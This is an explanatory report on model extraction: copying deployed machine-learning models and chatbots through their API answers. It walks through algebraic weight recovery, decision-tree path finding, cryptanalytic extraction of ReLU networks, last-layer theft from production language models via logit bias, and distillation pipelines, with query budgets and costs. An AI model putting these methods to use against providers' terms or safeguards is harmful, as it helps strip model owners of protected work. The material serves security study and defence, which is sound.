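# Copying a deployed AI model through its answers: the expertise, compute and time it takes

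## What it means to copy a model through its answers

Model extraction, which many researchers call model stealing, means reproducing a machine-learning model's behaviour or internal parameters from its answers to queries. Someone sends the model many inputs, keeps the outputs, and uses the pairs to build a second model that behaves like the first. This does not require breaking into a computer. The original is the target model and the imitation is the copy, which research papers also call a student, surrogate or substitute.

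In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied small models hosted on the online prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They had trained these models themselves to stand in for a victim's. The models mostly sorted records into categories. A decade later, the targets include chatbots that write software. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its response) from its Claude models to improve their own.

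### What the user sees

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The provider runs the model on its own machines and usually charges by use. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers therefore don't need their own hardware or expertise, but that the same access lets a copier query the model and record its answers. The customer never receives the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every output. The provider also keeps the training data and, usually, the details of the model's design.

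APIs differ in how much they return for each query. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of output for a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. From least to most detailed, the API may return only a label, such as "cat"; the label and a confidence score, which is the probability the model attaches to that label; scores for the few likeliest labels; scores for all labels; or logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. The copier learns more from each query when the output is more detailed, because a full set of scores shows not only that the model labelled a picture "cat" but also that "dog" scored fairly close behind and "truck" far behind.

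A chatbot returns text, sometimes with probability scores. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, explains how to request the log probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply and of a few alternatives at each position.

Newer models also produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. The trace would be excellent material for training a copy, but the big providers withhold it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its current models, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, and on the newest models they get no reasoning text unless they ask. They pay for the full hidden reasoning either way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same terms for GPT-5.5. The policy applies to models that OpenAI hosts, while its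 downloadable gpt-oss models expose their raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

### The definition, and two words that go with it

Write the target as a function $f$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. The copier can send at most $B$ queries. This is the query budget, and it may reflect the copier's money or the provider's patience. The copier picks $N \le B$ inputs and records the pairs

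$$D = \{(x_1, f(x_1)), \ldots, (x_N, f(x_N))\}.$$

From some family $H$ of possible models, the copier then looks for the one whose outputs on those inputs differ least from the target's:

$$g = \arg\min_{h \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(h(x_i), f(x_i)).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the copy's output departs from the target's, and $g$ is the copy. Apart from some notation, this is the definition that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give for copying a language model's functionality. The true answers appear nowhere in it. The copier doesn't need a set of questions that people have already answered, because the target does the answering, mistakes included. And the sum runs only over the $N$ inputs the copier thought to send, so a small loss guarantees nothing about the rest. (Some attacks skip the training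 and solve for the parameters with algebra, but they too work from queries and answers.)

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. In the classic version, the copy learns from the target's probabilities after they have been softened by a "temperature" $T$. The copier raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the target gives a picture 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck. With $T = 2$ these become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, which increases the influence on the loss of the smaller probabilities, which reflect that cats resemble dogs more than trucks. A copier who gets only text from a chatbot doesn't have these probabilities, so they train on the words instead. The loss then rises whenever the copy gives a low probability to the token that the target wrote next.

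Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model, the base model, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can be combined with distillation, because distillation refers to the source of the examples and fine-tuning to the starting point of the training. Someone who trains a freely available language model on a chatbot's replies is doing both. A copy can also be trained from scratch, but then it has to learn from the collected pairs everything a base model would already have learned, including grammar.

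### When providers call it theft

Anthropic describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. However, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that many providers' terms of service forbid distilling their models. Anthropic accuses the three laboratories of breaching its terms, accessing its models from places where it doesn't sell, and using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

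The formula above applies equally to a company shrinking its own model and to a rival copying someone else's, so "theft" is a judgement about permission, made in this case by the providers whose models are copied. The law protects those providers less than the word suggests. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) observes that current legislation protects models as trade secrets, and that owners lose this protection once a model leaks. That may be one reason why providers put so much effort into their terms of service and into spotting copiers early.

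### Weight theft, data extraction and prompt extraction

Reports of "stolen" models often run together several attacks that leave the attacker holding quite different things.

Weight theft means taking the file that contains the model's parameters, usually by intrusion or through an insider. The thief then has the target model itself and doesn't need to train anything. In a report on securing weights, RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, all of which the thief gets at once. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which cites 38 distinct routes of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. A copier who works through the API needs none of those routes, but has to build the copy and ends up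 with only an approximation of the target.

Data extraction is an attempt to recover a model's training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and an attacker can sometimes prompt one into repeating it, such as an email address. The attack succeeds if an output closely matches a real training record. Prompt extraction is an attempt to recover the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a business puts in front of a customer's messages. The attacker learns how the business set the model up for one product but does not get a copy of the model.

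The literature uses the term "model extraction" inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues' survey of language models applies it to all of these attacks except weight theft, though it gives each its own formula. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats data reconstruction separately, but defines model extraction as learning about a model's architecture and parameters, which leaves out most of what people copying a chatbot want. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes stealing a model's functionality from inferring its design, and the functionality is what a competitor can sell. One attack can also help with another. Tramèr and colleagues found that some copies revealed information about the training data, because certain kinds of model contain records from their training data.

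### Three ways for a copy to be good

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals, and much confusion about how hard copying is comes from mixing them up.

Task accuracy is the probability that the copy's answer $g(x)$ matches the correct answer $y$ on the inputs that matter for the job. Fidelity is the probability that the copy's answer matches the target's answer $f(x)$, whether or not the target is right. Functional equivalence requires $g(x) = f(x)$ on every possible input, including ones no user would send.

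Suppose a spam filter sorts 60 of 100 difficult emails correctly. One copier starts from a strong base model and produces a copy that sorts 95 correctly, with all five mistakes on emails the filter got right. The copy's task accuracy is 95%, but its fidelity is 55% because it agrees with the filter on only 55 emails. Another copier produces a copy that gives the filter's answer on all but two emails, both of which the filter got right. This copy has 98% fidelity and 58% task accuracy.

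A competitor who wants to sell spam filtering would choose the accurate copy, because reproducing the original's mistakes wouldn't help its customers. A spammer would want the faithful copy. They could privately test as many messages as they like on it, and send one to the real filter only after it gets through the copy. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) calls these motives theft and reconnaissance.

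The gap between accuracy and fidelity is this wide only because the filter is so poor. If the target and the copy each classify 95 of the same 100 emails correctly, they must agree on at least 90. So when the target is strong and each question has one right answer, a copier who aims for accuracy also gets a good deal of fidelity.

The last few percentage points of fidelity are harder to reach. Jagielski and colleagues labelled a set of clothing pictures with a target classifier, repeatedly trained copies on those labels, and checked how often the resulting models agreed. On ordinary test pictures, agreement stayed at about 93% even when they fixed the random choices made in training, leaving only the tiny irregularities of the graphics processors. With nothing fixed, agreement fell to 67% on pictures altered to fool the target and to 60% on random noise. The classifier was tiny by present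 standards, but the result suggests that any fidelity figure means little unless one knows which inputs it covers.

The most anyone can recover from a model's answers alone is a functionally equivalent copy. Many networks use a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling everything that enters such a unit and halving everything that leaves it doesn't change the network's outputs. Different sets of parameters can therefore produce identical behaviour, and no question put to the model will reveal which set the provider has. Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking whether two networks are equivalent, when both sets of weights are known, is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no efficient general method is known. NIST cites them for the broader claim that extracting a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard.

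"The same answer" is hard to define for chatbots, since two replies can differ in every sentence and still agree in substance. The campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which suggests that the copiers cared about task accuracy and not about reproducing Claude's errors.

### What "accessible" has to mean

This report tests the assessment that copying a model is less accessible than automated phishing, which is the use of AI to research targets and to write and send deceptive messages with little human work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that AI already did this about as well as human experts.

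The closest published rating of copying only partly supports this. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) scores attacks on AI systems. Its entry on copying, *Model Extraction*, rates the difficulty "Low-Moderate" and calls the attack relatively easy where a provider has no access controls or query limits. On the guide's scale, which Transcend's *The AI Threat Landscape* reprints, "low" means minimal skill, low cost and readily available tools, while "moderate" means technical expertise and a significant number of queries or amount of computing, so the rating covers a wide range. Practitioners had mixed views even before the chatbot boom. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), four of those who dismissed model stealing as a threat said it was hard to carry out, but thirteen cited the particulars of their own use of AI.

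A fair comparison needs the ingredients kept apart. There are five:

- Skill, meaning what the copier must know or be able to hire. Writing a script that calls an API takes little of it. Running a training job, and telling whether the result is any good, takes more.
- Money, for query fees, wages and rented machines.
- Compute, the processor time that training and testing the copy use up. Money buys most of it, though Anthropic argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, which export controls keep from some buyers.
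- Elapsed time, from the first query to a copy that works. A slow copier may finish after the provider has already replaced the target.
- The chance that someone stops the attempt before it pays. A provider that closes the copier's accounts halfway through leaves them with half a dataset, which may or may not be enough to train on.

RAND's scale combines skill, cost, compute and defences into one grade and leaves out elapsed time. None of these five factors can be scored for copying in general, because copies range from a spammer's private stand-in for one filter to a commercial rival to a leading chatbot, and the effort they take varies enormously.

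## Recovering a model exactly from its answers

At the easy end of that range, some models are so simple that each answer gives the copier an equation in the unknown parameters. With enough equations, the copier can solve for the parameters without training anything.

Logistic regression, an old and still common method for yes-or-no decisions, is the clearest case. The model describes each input by $d$ numbers, called features (for an email, perhaps its length and its number of links). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability of "yes":

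$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can reverse the conversion by taking the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b.$$

This is a linear equation with $d$ unknown weights and one unknown constant, so $d + 1$ queries are enough, and random queries almost always work.

For example, a model might have two features, with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$. The copier sends (0, 0) and gets back 0.622, whose log-odds are 0.5. Both features are zero, so the log-odds equal $b$. The query (1, 0) returns 0.924, with log-odds of 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The query (0, 1) returns 0.378, with log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. After three queries the copier has a functionally equivalent copy. Working only from the three-decimal answers shown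 here changes the results slightly, to 2.000 and −0.996 for the weights and 0.498 for $b$.

### Live services in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack against Amazon's prediction service. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds to copy one that predicted people's income. The income model took longer because Amazon's software first sorted each number into a range, and the researchers had to find where the ranges began and ended. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction, so the two copies cost 7 and 15 cents. Both matched the originals on every input the researchers tried.

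Decision trees needed a different method because they have no formula to reverse. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the input. Each path through it ends in a "leaf", which holds a label and a confidence score. The researchers noticed that different leaves often have different scores, so a score can identify the leaf that an input has reached. Their path-finding method starts from one input and changes one feature at a time. Suppose a red object of size 50 reaches a certain leaf, while red objects of sizes 0 and 100 reach other leaves. By repeatedly halving the gaps, the copier finds that the answer changes at 40 and at 60. The copier then tries other colours and finds that only red leads to this leaf. It now has the leaf's full rule (red, and between 40 and 60), plus several inputs that reached unfamiliar leaves. It repeats the search from each of those inputs until it finds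 no new leaves.

BigML, the service that hosted the trees, made this easier by accepting queries with features left blank and naming the feature at which the tree stopped. A copier could start with a blank query and read the tree from the top down. Tramèr and colleagues copied a credit-scoring tree this way with 1,150 queries in 631 seconds, and a tree built from a survey about steak with 4,013 queries in 2,088 seconds. They spent most of that time waiting for BigML, which took about half a second per answer. The steak tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, and without blank features the method missed much of it. BigML let owners charge for predictions, so a customer who needed more than 1,150 answers from the credit model had a financial reason to copy it first.

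### When the API returns only a label

The obvious defence is to return only "yes" or "no" instead of scores. A copier then can't write down the equations above, but can still look for inputs where the answer changes.

In the worked example, (0, 0) gives "yes" and (0, 1) gives "no". The copier repeatedly halves the gap between these points and finds that the answer changes at (0, 0.5). A similar search along the other feature finds a change at (−0.25, 0). The total $w \cdot x + b$ is zero at both points where the answer changes, so the second weight is $-2b$ and the first is $4b$. The copier can't determine the value of $b$, but knows it is positive because (0, 0) gives "yes". Every positive $b$ produces the same labels, so the copy is still exact for anyone who doesn't need the probabilities.

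Each halving takes one query, and ten halvings narrow a gap only to about a thousandth of its original width. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy yes-or-no models this way, compared with 41 when they had scores. For models that choose among several categories, they instead trained copies on the returned labels, concentrating their queries where the current copy was least certain. That took 26,000 queries on average, a hundred times as many as solving equations, but at Amazon's price at the time they would have cost only $2.60.

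Rounding the scores was a weaker defence. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on these models, and even with two or three places the attack worked far better than with labels alone.

### Finding the bends in a neural network

Neural networks look much harder to solve, because each output depends on thousands of weights multiplied together in layers. Many of them use the unit from the previous section that turns negative numbers into zero, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). If a network contains only ReLUs and weighted sums, its output changes along straight lines, except at sharp bends where the input to one of its units (or "neurons") crosses zero. Each bend therefore reveals something about one neuron.

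Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these bends to recover whole networks. Their attack picks a random line through the space of inputs and measures the output's slope at different points along it, each time by comparing the answers to two almost identical queries. If the slopes at two points differ, the output bends somewhere between them, and the attack locates the bend by repeatedly halving the interval.

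Suppose that a neuron receives $3x_1 - x_2 - 3$ and that the network multiplies its output by 2. The neuron's input is zero at (1, 0), so the network bends there. On the side where the neuron is active, the slope along $x_1$ is higher by 6 and the slope along $x_2$ is lower by 2. The rest of the network has the same slope on both sides, so it cancels out of the difference. From the changes of 6 and −2, the copier concludes that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. If they are 3 and −1, the constant must be −3 to make the neuron's input zero at (1, 0).

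The copier doesn't know the true size of these weights, but the next layer can make up for any positive factor. The copier does need the sign, which determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active. The 2020 attack had to find signs separately, and in the general case this work grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

Once the copier has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and move on to the second layer, whose inputs they can't set directly. About half of the first layer's neurons are at zero for any given input, and the copier can't learn the weights leading out of those neurons from that input. They have to combine several bends to recover each neuron in the second layer. Errors also grow with depth: an error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which was too large to recover the third. The researchers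 solved this by adding a step that made each recovered layer more precise before they moved on to the next.

Researchers recovered a digit-recognising network with 100,480 parameters in about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about one part in 30 million. A smaller but deeper network, with 4,020 parameters, took about 370,000 queries. The method required the copier to know the network's layout, send any numbers as input, and see the raw output, which the target had to calculate with 64-bit precision.

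### Going deeper, and doing it with labels

Since then, most progress has been in extracting deeper networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks could not get past the third hidden layer in practice. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had announced in 2024 that they could extract a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but their experiments assumed the sizes of the weights were known and recovered only the signs. Liu and colleagues found that earlier attacks stalled because, in deeper layers, the copier often had too few independent equations and mistook bends caused by later layers for bends in the layer under attack.

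With both problems fixed, they extracted networks from start to finish that had eight hidden layers, each only eight neurons wide. One copy was very accurate on 73% of the input space but lacked some of the weights it needed for the rest. When the layers were twice as wide, the attack got stuck at the seventh layer. Even when the researchers attacked each layer separately, with the earlier layers given, attacking a network took about 210 million to 880 million queries and 2 to 28 hours on a desktop processor.

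Recovering a model is harder still when it returns only labels. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first practical demonstration, on networks with few neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) described a method whose running time should grow only polynomially with network size. But according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack, and the difficulty grows exponentially with depth.

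The newest result is from September 2026. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied trained networks using only the labels they output and knowledge of their layout. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified pictures of digits or clothing. The copies chose the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of inputs, but the researchers measured this on random noise, not pictures.

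These networks have only about 14,000 parameters, yet the attacks needed between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. At the price and speed of Amazon's service in 2016, sending 5 billion queries one at a time would cost over $500,000 and take 17 years. Sending 106 billion that way would cost over $10 million and take more than three centuries. So hiding the scores is a serious obstacle to exact recovery of even a tiny deep network, though it barely protected the simple models of 2016.

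### One layer of a production language model

Commercial language models are far larger than any of these networks, but researchers have recovered part of some of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the last layer rather than the first.

Before a language model picks its next token, it summarises everything it has read so far in a list of $k$ numbers, the hidden state. The last layer turns this list into one score for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary:

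$$z = W s,$$

where $s$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the list of scores and $W$ is a table of weights with $v$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $k$ is the model's hidden width, and it is much smaller than $v$. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's original LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192.

This means the scores reveal the hidden width. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two. Each list of five scores is then a mixture of the same two lists, the columns of $W$. However many prompts the copier sends, every list after the second will be a combination of the first two. Geometrically, all the lists lie on a plane inside a five-dimensional space, and the plane's dimension is the hidden width. For a real model, the copier collects several thousand lists and calculates how many independent directions they contain. Rounding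 errors add extra directions, but these are much weaker than the real ones. On five of six open models, this method gave the true width to within one. The exception was the small version of GPT-2, where it found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

No commercial API returned the complete list of scores. But OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The researchers could read the whole list by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five.

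The same calculation recovers the last layer, up to an unknown $k \times k$ matrix $G$. Replacing $W$ with $WG$ and multiplying the hidden state by $G^{-1}$ leaves every score the same, so no one can tell from the scores which version the provider uses. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but didn't do it, and they kept the GPT-3.5 widths secret at OpenAI's request.

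No one had taken precise parameters from a deployed language model before, but the attack recovered only the last layer, which is a small part of the model. The last layer holds about 2% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, whose weights are public, and about 0.4% in the 65-billion version. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the one before it.

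They warned the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now return a log probability only for the token the model produced, and no longer offer logit bias. The 2024 attack doesn't work under these restrictions.

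Some information still gets out despite the restrictions. Ellis and colleagues sampled the same prompts repeatedly until they had probabilities for enough shared tokens, and measured how long the models took to respond. Across 32 open models, their estimates of the hidden width were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and the total size were off by about half. The method typically took around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million. It recovers no weights, so the restrictions seem to have worked rather well.

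### Why nobody has recovered a whole language model

As of late 2026, no published method recovers all the parameters of a modern language model from its answers. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues called this impractical for models with billions of parameters, and the papers published since don't change that.

Extending the attacks on ReLU networks to language models faces several obstacles. The attacks measure slopes by changing an input very slightly, but a language model takes words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The attacks also can't handle some parts of language models, including attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Most language models use smoother units than the ReLU, without sharp bends. Even the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA is about 70,000 times the size of the network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered in 2020.

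The efficient query attacks also depend on high-precision arithmetic and small, simple networks, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a paper on extracting weights by measuring a chip's power consumption. The paper rules out these attacks for its own image models, which use 16-bit numbers. Commercial language models often run at 16 bits or fewer.

Researchers are working on these obstacles separately, and nobody has yet combined the results into an attack on a full model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require the copier to know the layout. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers a type of block that many language models contain, but the copier feeds numbers into the block and reads its output directly, whereas a complete model has other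 layers on both sides of it. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to recover attention weights in what it calls a "somewhat simplified setting" without immediate implications, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) continues that work.

The skill needed depends on how closely the target fits a published method. Solving for a logistic regression takes school algebra and a short script. For ReLU networks, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov have put their code online, as have Liu and colleagues, so a copier whose target meets every condition of the method could perhaps recover it without fully understanding the mathematics. When a target breaks one of the conditions, as commercial models do, the copier has to do original research. Ito and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to help write and check their code, but say the ideas were their own.

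A company that wants a rival to a chatbot can train its own model on the chatbot's answers without recovering any of the original's parameters.

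## Training an imitation, and how many queries it takes

Training a copy requires prompts, the target's answers to them and a base model. Zhao and colleagues divide the work into generating queries, collecting responses and training. Copiers also have to clean up the answers and test the copy, and they often send the target more prompts after seeing the test results.

### From a goal to a working copy

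A copier starts by deciding which behaviour to copy and how to measure success. Copying a chatbot's general behaviour calls for broad, varied prompts, while copying one skill calls for prompts that exercise that skill. This step should produce a list of tasks and a set of test questions to keep out of the training data. Relying on one average score can hide differences between copies. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of copying the same language model. Two of them produced copies that each averaged about 61% across six tests, but one copy scored 5 points higher than the other on a general-knowledge exam and 7 points lower on school mathematics.

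The copier then turns the list of tasks into prompts. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) copied image classifiers by sending them photographs from large public collections. Many of the photographs showed nothing the classifiers had learned to recognise. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) sent sentences from Wikipedia, and even random strings of words, to models built on BERT, a language model that anyone could download. The target model can also generate the prompts. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 examples written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce thousands of new instructions in the same style, along with answers.

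Prompts fail when they don't bring out the behaviour the copier wants. One model that Krishna and colleagues copied answered questions about a passage of text. Purely random questions didn't work on it, because real questions usually share words with the passage, so the researchers built each question from words in the passage and put a word such as "what" in front. These questions were still nonsense, but they were good enough to train on.

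Each prompt and its answer make a training pair, but some answers are useless. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for *s1* (2025) and dropped 4,913 of 59,029 questions because of API errors. A face-analysis service that Orekondy and colleagues copied returned nothing for pictures without a face. Krishna and colleagues also tried a question-answering model that could reply that a question had no answer, and it gave this reply to 97% of the random-word questions. The copy scored 27 out of 100 on questions that did have answers, while the target scored 82.

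Next, the copier filters the pairs. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions with formatting faults, such as references to missing pictures, which left 51,581. They then removed every question that either of two freely available models could answer, which left 24,496. From these they drew 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces. They did not remove wrong answers, and only 53.6% of the final 1,000 were correct according to another model they used as a grader. This didn't matter much to them, because they wanted the copy to learn how the target reasons. A copier who wanted the copy to learn facts would have to filter more strictly, and checking facts is harder when a question has no reference answer.

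Fine-tuning the base model on the filtered pairs produces the copy. Too little training leaves the base model almost unchanged, while too much, or the wrong kind, can damage it. With one method in Liu and colleagues' comparison, more than half of the four-word sequences in the copy's replies were repeats. A copy can also pick up unintended habits. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because it was trained on short answers from text-davinci-003.

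Finally, the copier compares the copy with the target on new prompts. Orekondy and colleagues had no access to the face-analysis service's test data, so they collected its answers on about 5,000 pictures, screened them by hand and used them as the test. The usual mistake is to test too narrowly. The copy of the question-answering model scored 87 out of 100 for overlap with the target's answers on real questions, but only 59 on made-up questions about Wikipedia passages, even though it had trained on questions of that kind.

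After testing shows where the imitation is weak, the copier can send the target more prompts on those topics until the query budget runs out. But more answers may not help if the base model is too small or lacks the knowledge needed to learn from them.

### What the copy learns to match

When the target returns only text, the copier trains the copy to predict that text one token at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, the loss is

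$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln g(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $g(\ldots)$ is the probability that the copy gives to the target's next token after reading the prompt and the reply so far. A token to which the copy gives a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.1 adds 2.30. Training changes the copy's weights to reduce the total.

Alpaca and s1 both used this objective, which requires only the target's text. For s1, that text included the reasoning trace, which Google's API returned at the time, so the copy learned the intermediate steps as well as the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up, s1.1, that used traces from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Someone copying OpenAI's or Anthropic's current models would get only the final answers and perhaps summaries of the reasoning.

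Some APIs return a probability for every possible output, and the copy can then learn to match all of them:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\sum_{k} f_k(x) \ln g_k(x).$$

Here $f_k(x)$ and $g_k(x)$ are the probabilities that the target and the copy give to category $k$. Take the earlier picture, to which the target gives 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for truck. One copy gives the same probabilities, while another has dog and truck the wrong way round. If the copier knows only that the target's label was "cat", both copies have a loss of 0.11, and nothing in the training corrects the second one. With the full probabilities, the losses are 0.36 and 0.53, so training pushes the second copy towards the first. (Even a perfect match has a loss above zero, because the target itself is uncertain.)

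For a language model, the sum has to cover the whole vocabulary at every position in the reply. Commercial chatbots return far less information than this requires. The two models also have to split text into the same tokens, or the copier needs a way to convert between the two sets of tokens.

According to *Caliber* (2026), full scores let a copier train with far fewer examples than labels alone. How much they help seems to depend on the number of categories. Orekondy and colleagues copied a classifier that recognised 256 kinds of object. With only the top label, the copy reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with full probabilities. The two highest probabilities brought it to 91%, and the five highest to 96%. Krishna and colleagues lost almost no accuracy by using only labels. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% for their copy of a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and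 negative, and from 77.8% to 77.1% on a three-category task. With two or three categories, the target's scores for its lower-ranked choices probably don't add much information.

A third option is to use the target as a grader. The copy writes two replies to the same prompt and the target picks the better one. A common way to learn from such choices is direct preference optimisation, which uses the loss

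$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\ln \frac{g(y^+ \mid x)}{g_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{g(y^- \mid x)}{g_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

In this formula, $y^+$ is the better reply, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $g_0$ is the copy before this stage of training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference in brackets. The loss falls when the copy makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the target instead gives each reply a score, and training raises the copy's average score.

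Grading corrects the mistakes the copy actually makes, whereas a copy that trains on the target's text sees only good replies. But the copier can't collect all the grades in advance, because the copy's replies change as it learns. The copier has to keep querying the target during training to grade the new replies.

Some methods try to get this benefit without grades. SODA, one of the six methods that Liu and colleagues compared, treats the target's reply as the better one and the copy's reply as the worse one. Another, GAD, trains a separate model to tell the target's replies from the copy's, and uses that model's output to guide the copy. With 1,000 queries, SODA's average accuracy was 61.12%, about the same as the 61.10% from plain next-token training, while GAD's was lower, at 55.80%.

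### Query budgets by kind of model

The table shows what researchers have achieved with trained copies. For the image classifiers, they used randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million pictures. For the text classifiers, they used text from Wikipedia.

| Target | Base model | Queries or examples | Measure of success | Target | Copy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
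| Classifier for 256 kinds of object (Orekondy and colleagues) | ResNet-34, already trained on ImageNet | 60,000 queries | Accuracy | 78.8% | 75.4% | 3.4 points |
| Classifier for 200 bird species (Orekondy and colleagues) | ResNet-34, already trained on ImageNet | 60,000 queries | Accuracy | 76.5% | 68.0% | 8.5 points |
| Classifier for positive and negative reviews (Krishna and colleagues) | BERT-large | 67,349 queries | Accuracy | 93.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 points |
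| Classifier for whether one sentence follows from another (Krishna and colleagues) | BERT-large | 392,702 queries | Accuracy | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 points |
| text-davinci-003 (Taori and colleagues) | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 examples | Wins in blind comparisons | 89 | 90 | None found |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59,029 questions sent, 1,000 examples used | Accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 points (one problem) |
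| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (Liu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 queries | Average accuracy on six tests | Not listed | 61.1% | Unknown |

The table does not show that reasoning models are easier to copy than bird classifiers, because the base models became far more capable between 2018 and 2026 and the tests have little in common. All of the language models in the table are much weaker than today's leading chatbots, and nobody knows how many queries it would take to match one of those chatbots on all kinds of tasks.

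The apparent tie between Alpaca and text-davinci-003 rests on 179 comparisons, which five of Alpaca's student authors judged. The test used single questions about everyday tasks such as writing emails, and the students acknowledged that it might be too small and too uniform. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003 did.

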